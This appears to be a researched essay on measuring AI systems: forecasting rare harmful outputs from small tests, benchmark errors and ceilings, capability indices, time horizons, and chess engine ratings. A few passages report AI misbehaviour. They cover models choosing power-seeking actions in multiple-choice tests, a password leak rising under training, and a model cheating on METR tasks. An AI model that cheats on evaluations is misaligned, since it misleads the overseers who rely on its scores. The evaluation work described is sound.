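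The theory does not guarantee that a language model's risk scores behave like this, or that ten scores from a small test are extreme enough for the line to hold. Jones and colleagues support their choice with an analogy to training, during which a language model's prediction error falls along a power law. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

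### Fitting the tail or the whole curve

Jones and colleagues compared their method with one that fits a normal curve using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. They generated about 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous substances. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each topic. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be.

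On average, the tail method's forecasts were off by 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, and the normal curve's were off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the normal curve in 72%. Averaging the published results over deployment sizes shows how the errors depended on the size of the test.

| Queries tested | Average log error, line through the ten highest | Average log error, normal curve fitted to all |
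|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

Larger tests improve the tail method's predictions because the ten highest scores lie further out in the tail, making up the top 1% of 1,000 queries compared with the top 10% of 100. Larger tests hardly improve the normal curve's predictions, which suggests that the curve's main problem is its shape.

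A curve can fit the middle well and still miss the extreme, because the ordinary queries largely determine its mean and SD. Suppose the scores follow a logistic curve. Its tail is exponential, but like the t curve described earlier, it is hard to tell from a normal curve near the middle. A normal curve with the same mean and SD puts the one-in-100,000 score at 4.3 SD above the mean, but the true value is 6.3 SD. Scores above 4.3 SD would occur about once in 2,300 queries, over 40 times as often as the normal curve predicts. A line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores would give 6.4 SD, very close to the true value.

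If the scores really were normal, the line would be the worse method, because it would put the one-in-100,000 score at 4.6 SD instead of 4.3 and overestimate the risk. The results favour the tail method for these scores, but not for every kind of data. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose undesirable actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. On single questions, the tail method's error in probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the normal curve, but the two did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions.

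Small errors in predicting the extreme scores can become very large errors in predicting how often a model will cross a danger threshold. On average, the tail method's forecasts of that frequency were off by a factor of about 6 and the normal curve's by a factor of about 4,500 (average log errors of 0.8 and 3.7).

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts made from 900 queries about the risk at 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. Since the average log error was 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of more than 2,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of that size would change them little in absolute terms.

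Underestimates are more dangerous here, because they make a model look safer than it is. But overestimates can delay a useful product or send auditors after the wrong problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared two other methods on small models. One was more accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally. The other tended to overestimate, but could score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

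### Where the line can fail

With only ten points, chance has a large effect on the forecast. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at about 1 in 1,000, but in one test out of ten that score's true rarity would lie outside the range from 1 in 330 to 1 in 19,500. Jones and colleagues halved the log error for threshold crossings by averaging the forecasts from many random test sets, but a developer with a single small test cannot do this. Schwarzer and Niekum show that chance variation in the ten points also makes forecasts too high on average, which may help explain why the method overestimated more often than it underestimated.

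They found the opposite bias when they tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. The researchers had split the prompts at random, so differences between testers and users did not cause the error. But a small random sample can still miss a rare kind of prompt that appears in the larger set, and the fitted line then describes only the common kinds.

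Anthropic compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from temperatures measured near the surface. The comparison also illustrates a weakness of the method. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer above much colder water, and measurements taken only in that layer would not reveal the sudden drop.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. But users may find new uses for a model, or behave differently from the people who tested it. Attackers can also learn from each answer and change their next query, much as opponents have searched for weaknesses in strong Go programs. Their queries are not random draws, so the number of queries no longer determines how extreme the worst one will be. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line as real queries arrive, which would help with gradual changes but less when someone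 suddenly discovers a new use or weakness.

Another concern is how far the forecast extrapolates. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. It is easy to extend the fitted line that far, but no experiment has shown that the tail stays straight over that range.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the line fits better. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the real toxic prompts. But making a model more predictable doesn't necessarily make it safer. In a trial without the usual safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

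### Rare answers to the same query

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses harmful answers in other words. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer normally takes a great many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts as

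(its probability under the original model) ÷ (its probability under the altered copy),

and the average over all samples, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

For example, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the copy. In 500 samples, the copy would produce it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing the answer. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

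They also sampled five small models directly, giving each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In a test of 100 requests, with 100 tries each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Some increase is inevitable when picking the worst of 25, but one this large shows that a single wording is a poor guide to a request's risk.

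Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the risk of new queries. If a fraction F of the tested queries lies at or below a risk threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 63%. The forecasts were reliable, but the task was easier than forecasting for a real deployment. The researchers randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into tested and "new" queries, so the test probably included other rewordings of many of the "new" requests. The formula gives zero for any threshold that no tested query exceeded, so forecasting beyond the highest tested risk requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line.

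Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal workings and another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using an altered copy of the model by giving more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

### Choosing between the average, the best and the worst

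Whether to compare systems by their average, best or worst results depends on how much a single success or failure matters. In *On Jaggedness*, an essay on the uneven abilities of AI systems, Coey (2026) argues that the best result matters most when one success is enough. A mathematician who can check proofs easily needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail. The worst result matters most when one failure can cause irreversible harm.

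In a long task where every step must succeed, the weakest step matters most. If a system has a 99% chance of completing each of 20 independent steps, it finishes the whole task 82% of the time. If its chance on one of those steps is instead 50%, it finishes 41% of the time, although its average success rate per step is still above 96%.

When harms add up, the right measure is the average harm per use, which combines how often failures happen with how bad they are. Suppose one model causes 1 unit of harm once in every 1,000 uses, and another causes 10,000 units once in every million uses. The second does ten times as much harm on average, but it would probably look perfect in a test of 1,000 queries. A small test therefore gives a poor estimate of average harm if most of the harm comes from rare failures.

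Coey also warns against judging AI's overall progress by its worst results. If a system's abilities are very uneven, then by the time it matches people on its weakest tasks, it will be far better than them on most others. Someone who waits until then will recognise its capabilities too late. This is a good argument about capability, but it does not make a dangerous failure more acceptable.

Worst cases are comparable only if every system faces the same number of queries, because a system that gets more queries has more chances to fail. The number of queries can also change how systems rank. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B after a few tries per request, but to more requests after about 1,000 tries.

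The queries must also come from the same distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often artificial prompts led to excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers estimated small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If a tenth of prompts pass one level of severity, and a tenth of those pass the next, five such levels give a probability of 1 in 100,000. The probabilities varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so the researchers present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often real users would see such answers.

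## Exams and benchmarks that run out of hard questions

In July 2026, 666 school pupils took the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai. The exam has six problems worth seven points each, and seven pupils earned all 42 points. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote), claimed perfect scores for their AI systems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points a year earlier.

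The organisers graded the two Chinese systems' solutions, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report. An investor announced full marks for four more systems, but he had AI agents do the grading.

### What a perfect paper leaves open

A system that solves each problem with probability p solves all six with probability p⁶, which is 5% when p = 0.61. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with failing up to 39% of such problems. The same calculation gave the limit of 1 in 330 for a model with no failures in 1,000 tests, but the limit here is much higher because there are only six problems.

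The calculation treats the problems as random draws from one pool, but they differ greatly in difficulty. In the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), all six members of the British team have full marks on the first problem, but only one has full marks on the third, and only that pupil has them on the sixth. If only the third and sixth are hard enough to trouble a very strong solver, a system with a perfect paper has passed two relevant tests, which is compatible with failing up to 78% of problems like them. Solving the hardest problems also does not guarantee success on the others. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists a member of the winning Chinese team who earned full marks on four problems, including the sixth, and 0 on the second.

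Luck matters more when many systems compete. A system that solves 70% of such problems has a 12% chance of a perfect score. If ten companies each enter a system this good, there is a 71% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

The Olympiad paper also has a measurement ceiling, so harder problems would be needed to show whether a system is better than the seven pupils. In *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, Husain (2026) reports that leading models fell short of top mathematicians in June 2026 on First Proof, a test of research-level problems. This is consistent with the Olympiad results a month later, because First Proof had harder problems and compared the models with top mathematicians rather than contestants under 20.

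### Faulty questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Its ceiling is 100% only if every task is sound. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a perfect solver scores about 90%, and a system at 88% has almost no room to raise its score.

FrontierMath shows how large the effect can be. Its problems are mostly unpublished and written by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed it with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, so errors had affected 42% of the benchmark. If every error had caused the right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%.

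In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of that time. They had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A reader would naturally have assumed that the other problems were too hard for the models, but many of them were probably faulty. (The near match between 57% and 58% is partly coincidence, because a model can earn a point on a faulty problem by making the same mistake as its author.)

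Few people can solve FrontierMath's problems, so errors in them are hard to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults that Epoch identified in January 2026. One was in the program that graded a problem, and fixing it changed the scores of models that had solved that problem correctly. The other was in a problem's wording. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that the total was 42% by the time human reviewers had finished.

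Faulty questions account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. If a tenth of the questions are faulty and a model fails all of them, they make up a fifth of its failures when it scores 50%, but two thirds when it scores 85%. An OpenAI audit from February 2026 found faulty problems concentrated among the failures on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software and automatic tests check the repairs. The audit covered the 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct repairs might score as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

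### From 5% to 98% in fourteen months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and some of its problems take a researcher several days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *The Epoch Brief* (2026), except the one in the last row, which comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

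| Date | Model | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | original | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 98% |

Part of the jump from 38% to 88% came from Epoch AI correcting 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removing 7. Epoch notes that scores rose across the board. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 problems that counted towards its score. If none of those 18 was flawed, it had already solved about 60% of the sound problems, so the real improvement was closer to a rise from 60% to 88%.

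OpenAI has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, but there is no sign that this raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch kept to itself.

The latest score corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, argued that new reasoning benchmarks can no longer combine all four of these properties: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade and being easier for human experts than for AI.

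*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems from a website devoted to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The test therefore needs no answer key, although someone must still translate each problem into Lean correctly. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

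Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom selected them, so a score of 3% is better than any person had done. A score of 100% at the Olympiad only equals the result of seven pupils. Nobody knows the highest possible score on the 68 problems, because some of the conjectures may have no proof or disproof.

### From test scores to a scale of ability

The Tier 4 scores in the table rise by 8 points, then 25, 50 and 10. Even without the corrections, we could not tell from these gains when ability grew fastest, because equal gains in score need not reflect equal gains in ability.

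Item response theory, which designers of human intelligence tests also use, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. It assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of different capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, the formula gives these scores:

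| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

Going from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability, going from 50% to 88% is two, and going from 88% to 98% is also two.

Epoch calculates the index by finding the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 on the current one.

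One more correct answer raises the estimate of capability, C, much more near the ceiling than in the middle of the range. On a test of 41 questions with α = 1, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the estimate by 0.1 units, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.7. If a perfect score were the only evidence, the estimate would be infinite.

The size of each gap also depends on the assumed curve. The formula uses the logistic curve, but one could instead use the normal curve or the lopsided one behind the score −log(−log p), which Jones and colleagues used for failure probabilities. The step from 88% to 98% is 1.4 times as large as the step from 27% to 50% on the normal curve, 1.9 times on the logistic curve and 2.9 times on the lopsided one. Several curves can fit benchmark results about equally well, and models keep nearly the same order under all of them, so the data support the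 order of the models much better than the distances between them.

Even if researchers found the right curve and built a true interval scale of success on test questions, it would not be an interval scale of capability. Running speed has equal units, and faster footballers tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Similarly, equal gains in answering mathematics questions need not be equal gains in mathematical ability. (Elo ratings largely avoid this problem because being good at chess mostly means winning games.) The objection also applies to how accurately a language model predicts text. Revenue has clear units too, but it depends on prices, competition and customers' habits as well as on what a model can do.

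### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting the curve

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t))),

where t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's time horizon. This is Epoch's formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, α is 0.6 and the logarithms are to base 2. It then succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

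Unlike the units of Epoch's index, hours have a true zero, and everyone understands them. Models also fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the curve describes a real pattern.

An extra hour of time horizon cannot mean the same gain in capability at every point on the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If every extra minute meant the same gain, this single update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

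Time horizons probably grow exponentially because the time people need multiplies as a task gets harder for them. An adult may answer a multiplication question a few seconds faster than a child, but need weeks of study for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an hour. Steady growth in a model's ability would then appear as exponential growth in its time horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from METR's own code. On a logarithmic axis, time horizons have risen in a fairly straight line, much like Epoch's index, so the two measures show similar progress.

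METR warned in May 2026 that its horizon estimates are also unreliable above 16 hours, because too few of its tasks are that long. Suppose ten tasks are long enough to test a model, and its true success rate on them is 50%. It will pass between three and seven of them 89% of the time. If the horizon estimate depended only on those ten tasks, with α = 0.6 as before, passing seven would make it seven times as long as passing three.

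Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its estimate by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, and a steeper curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

METR also has to decide what counts as a success. One recent model's estimate was 11 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. On the longest tasks, a few of these decisions can affect the estimates more than any real difference between two models.

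### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both show faster progress from about 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The same flaw could have affected both measures, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

Benchmarks released since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the new models. Their average α is about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, so the same gain in capability produces a larger gain in score. Epoch's formula can correct for differences in α only if the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, which is doubtful.

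METR's tasks change in a similar way as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single short actions, and most of the others are longer pieces of work. Progress appears to speed up at about the point where models move from the short actions to the longer work. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate rises by only 3 percentage points on single actions, but from 36% to 67% on a task with 20 steps. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like acceleration when the tasks get longer.

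In other data, Epoch found an acceleration in mathematics benchmarks and time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks. This could mean that a change in the tests caused the apparent acceleration, or that the acceleration was real but limited to certain skills. A test on which models from before and after 2024 all scored well away from 0 and 100% could help decide between these explanations, but few tests stay useful for that long.

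Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index, the ECI. But it maintains that the index is linear in capability, and that a change in its trend means a real change in the speed of progress. METR has repeatedly warned against assuming that results on its tidy software tasks apply to other work. Both organizations' measures are easier to defend when used to rank models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the two measures put models in largely the same order. Replacing the ECI with each model's rank changes the graph very little, since ECI and rank have a correlation of about 0.97.

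Even the ranking of models depends on the mix of subjects. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but Fable 5.1 beat it by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. A general index with more software tests could have put Fable 5.1 first.

### Which people count as the human baseline

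Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that human baselines often come from whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. They propose comparing AI systems with the whole population of the world instead. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

−log p,

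with logarithms to a chosen base B. If B is 10, a question that 1 person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that 1 in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. They take questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. For each question, they tell a model who took the test and how many answered correctly, then ask it what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language.

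As a check, Romero and colleagues had language models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the best model's predictions were off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the subgroup's own success rate. On TIMSS, the models' predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was between 0.5 and 0.7, while that of the subgroups' unadjusted rates was about 0.83. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the predictions worse on TIMSS, where countries differ greatly, which is a serious weakness in a method for estimating results across the whole world.

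Romero and colleagues also found that one level on their original scales represented different increases in difficulty for different skills. Each further level divided the estimated share of people who succeed by about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for the amount of material a task involves. Over three levels, the share falls by a factor of about 130 for knowledge and 33,000 for amount of material. Romero and colleagues therefore give each skill its own base. After this correction, current AI systems are further ahead in knowledge than in other skills, relative to people.

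Levels based on rarity are still not equal steps in ability. If ability follows a normal curve and B is 10, levels 1 to 4 lie 1.3, 2.3, 3.1 and 3.7 SD above the mean, so the steps get smaller. Human results also stop at level 9.9, the level of a question that only one of the roughly 8 billion people alive can answer.

### Ability that people cannot recognise

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that AI systems could become far better than the best people at some tasks without anyone noticing. Many tests treat experts' judgement as the right answer. Manheim imagines researchers in 1970 asking grandmasters to grade chess programs' moves. This method would work for decades, then fail once programs began to find winning moves that grandmasters would not play. Chess programs can still be compared by having them play each other, but most kinds of work have no such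 contest.

Suppose doctors examine 1,000 scans and find cancer in 50, but ten others also show cancers that no doctor can see. If systems are graded against the doctors' findings, one that copies the doctors scores 100%, while one that finds all 60 cancers scores 99%, because its ten extra findings count as false alarms. The better system scores lower until someone checks which patients later fell ill, and Manheim doubts that anyone would check.

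With treatments, even that evidence may never appear. If a system recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they will reject it, and nobody will learn whether the patient would have done better on it. Self-driving cars do leave a record of accidents, but they obey the speed limit, so the record cannot show whether they could drive safely at much higher speeds.

Manheim's argument is weaker for work that people can check without being able to do it themselves. He accepts that we would probably recognise superhuman mathematics, because a system could prove things that no person can. A randomised trial could compare a system's treatment recommendations with doctors' choices, even if no doctor understood why the system was right. But a hospital would want some evidence of safety before giving patients an unusual treatment, and a test that counts doctors' choices as correct would count against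 that treatment.

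## Chess, checkers and Go: how far the best play is from perfect play

The rules of chess determine who has won even if nobody understood the moves, so people can measure programs far better than any human player. Manheim points out that a grandmaster (a player with the highest chess title) could not tell by playing a program whether it was slightly or vastly superhuman. Games between programs show which is stronger but are a poor guide to how much stronger, because careful play usually ends in a draw.

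### Ratings and draws

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the formula behind chess ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points above the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This is the same curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 10/11, or 0.91, so the stronger player should score ten points for every one the opponent gets, for example by winning nine games out of eleven and drawing two. After each game, FIDE changes a top player's rating by 10 times the difference between the actual and the expected score, so a player with an expected score of 0.91 who draws loses about 4 rating points.

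Now suppose that one engine, as chess players call their programs, never loses to another. Its lead depends entirely on how often it wins.

| Wins | Draws | Average score | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 0.51 | 7 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
| 82% | 18% | 0.91 | 402 |

The engine in the first row may analyse many moves deeper than its opponent and understand every position better. But if the opponent makes a losing mistake in only 2% of games, the engine leads by just 7 points. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes, so the limit on the lead is a task ceiling.

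Organisers of engine contests therefore start the games from positions that favour one side, and have the engines play each position twice with colours reversed. Both games end in draws if the advantage is too small, and each engine wins once if it is too large. If the position is close to the border between a draw and a win, the stronger engine may win with the better side and draw with the worse one, which gives it 1.5 points out of 2. An engine that managed this every time would lead by 191 rating points, even if it led by only 7 from the normal starting position.

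In the final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship, the engine Stockfish beat its rival Leela Chess Zero by 57.5 to 42.5 over 100 games, according to the chess website Lichess (2025). That is a lead of about 53 Elo points, but a different choice of starting positions could have made it larger or smaller. Such contests may also no longer measure strength at ordinary chess, because two engines this good would rarely have let each other reach these starting positions.

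### Checkers: a champion with little left to gain

We know where the ceiling is in checkers, or draughts. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The researchers first worked backwards from the end of the game and computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. Then they searched forwards from the start until they had shown that each side can always steer the game into positions where it gets at least a draw.

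The best human player, the American mathematician Marion Tinsley, was already close to this limit. He lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years of serious play. In 1992 he played Schaeffer's program Chinook, winning four games, losing two and drawing 33. An opponent that beat him twice in 39 games and drew the rest would have a lead of just 18 Elo points. A perfect opponent might have done better, since Chinook was not yet perfect and may have missed some wins. But even six wins, with the other 33 games drawn, would mean a lead of only 54 points.

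So there was very little room to play better than Tinsley, although there was plenty of room to play better than an average player, who would have lost to him almost every time. Checkers players had noticed the problem long before the computer proof. Masters drew so often that tournament organisers began choosing the first three moves by lot. Engine contests now use unbalanced positions for the same reason.

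### The best engine, the best person and perfect chess

In chess, people are much further behind the programs. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since November 2010. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests engines, ranked Stockfish 17.1 first on its May 2026 blitz list with 3792. Taken at face value, the 988-point gap means Carlsen would draw about one game in 150 and win none.

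However, the two ratings come from separate pools. Elo points measure differences between players who have met each other or have opponents in common, and the engines on CCRL's list play only other engines. If CCRL added 300 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same. Ratings from different CCRL lists are not comparable either. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, and at 3829 in another shuffled variant, but the 264-point gap does not show that it plays the first variant better.

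*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), by Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth, estimates that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3,600 on the human scale. Regan and Haworth had an engine judge the moves of players at many levels, compared the average size of a player's errors with the player's rating, and extended the resulting line to zero errors. The best human ratings are some 800 points below 3,600, so the estimate relies on the line staying straight well beyond the data. The engine was also much weaker than today's, and would have counted some excellent moves as mistakes.

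The rating of perfect play can also be estimated from engine results. If a perfect player won 5% of its games against Stockfish 17.1 and drew the rest, its rating on CCRL's list would be about 3809, only 17 points above Stockfish's. But the 5% is a guess, and perfect play may not have a single rating, because the result also depends on the opponents and on how the player chooses between equally perfect moves. In a drawn position, many moves preserve the draw, and a perfect player has no reason to prefer the ones that set the opponent difficult problems. If it chose among them at random, it might draw quite often with grandmasters and get a lower rating than an imperfect player that chose the difficult ones.

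Chess endgames allow a direct comparison with perfect play. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, using the same backward method as in checkers. In the late 1970s, the programmer Ken Thompson had such a database for king and queen against king and rook, which grandmasters considered a fairly easy win for the queen. The American champion Walter Browne bet that he could beat the computer within 50 moves from a position where perfect play needed 31. He failed, but after studying the ending he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

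Some seven-piece endings take more than 500 perfect moves to win, and people cannot follow the logic of most of those moves. Such positions hardly ever occur in real games, so they are a poor guide to how well grandmasters play more common endings. But they show that perfect chess can be far beyond what people understand.

### Playing without a piece

Engines reach a different ceiling when they play people. An engine that beats grandmasters in every game already has the highest possible score, so a much stronger engine would score the same. A handicap makes the contest close enough to measure the engine's strength again. The engine starts without a knight at knight odds, a rook at rook odds, or its queen at queen odds.

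The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) have built special versions of it for such games, and these had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results of two early matches, against David Navara and Awonder Liang. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds programs, on the result of the third match, and Kaufman adds Fabiano Caruana's result in the same thread. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gives the scores against Hikaru Nakamura. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that the player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

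| Opponent | Handicap | Opponent's time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
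| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |

In games at odds, Leela scored 30% against Navara and, nine months later, 68% against Liang, who had almost the same rating. In ordinary games, both versions would have beaten both men nearly every time, so the win rate would not have shown the improvement. The later version used a neural network trained specially for games at odds, so part of the gain was in one particular skill, playing from a bad position.

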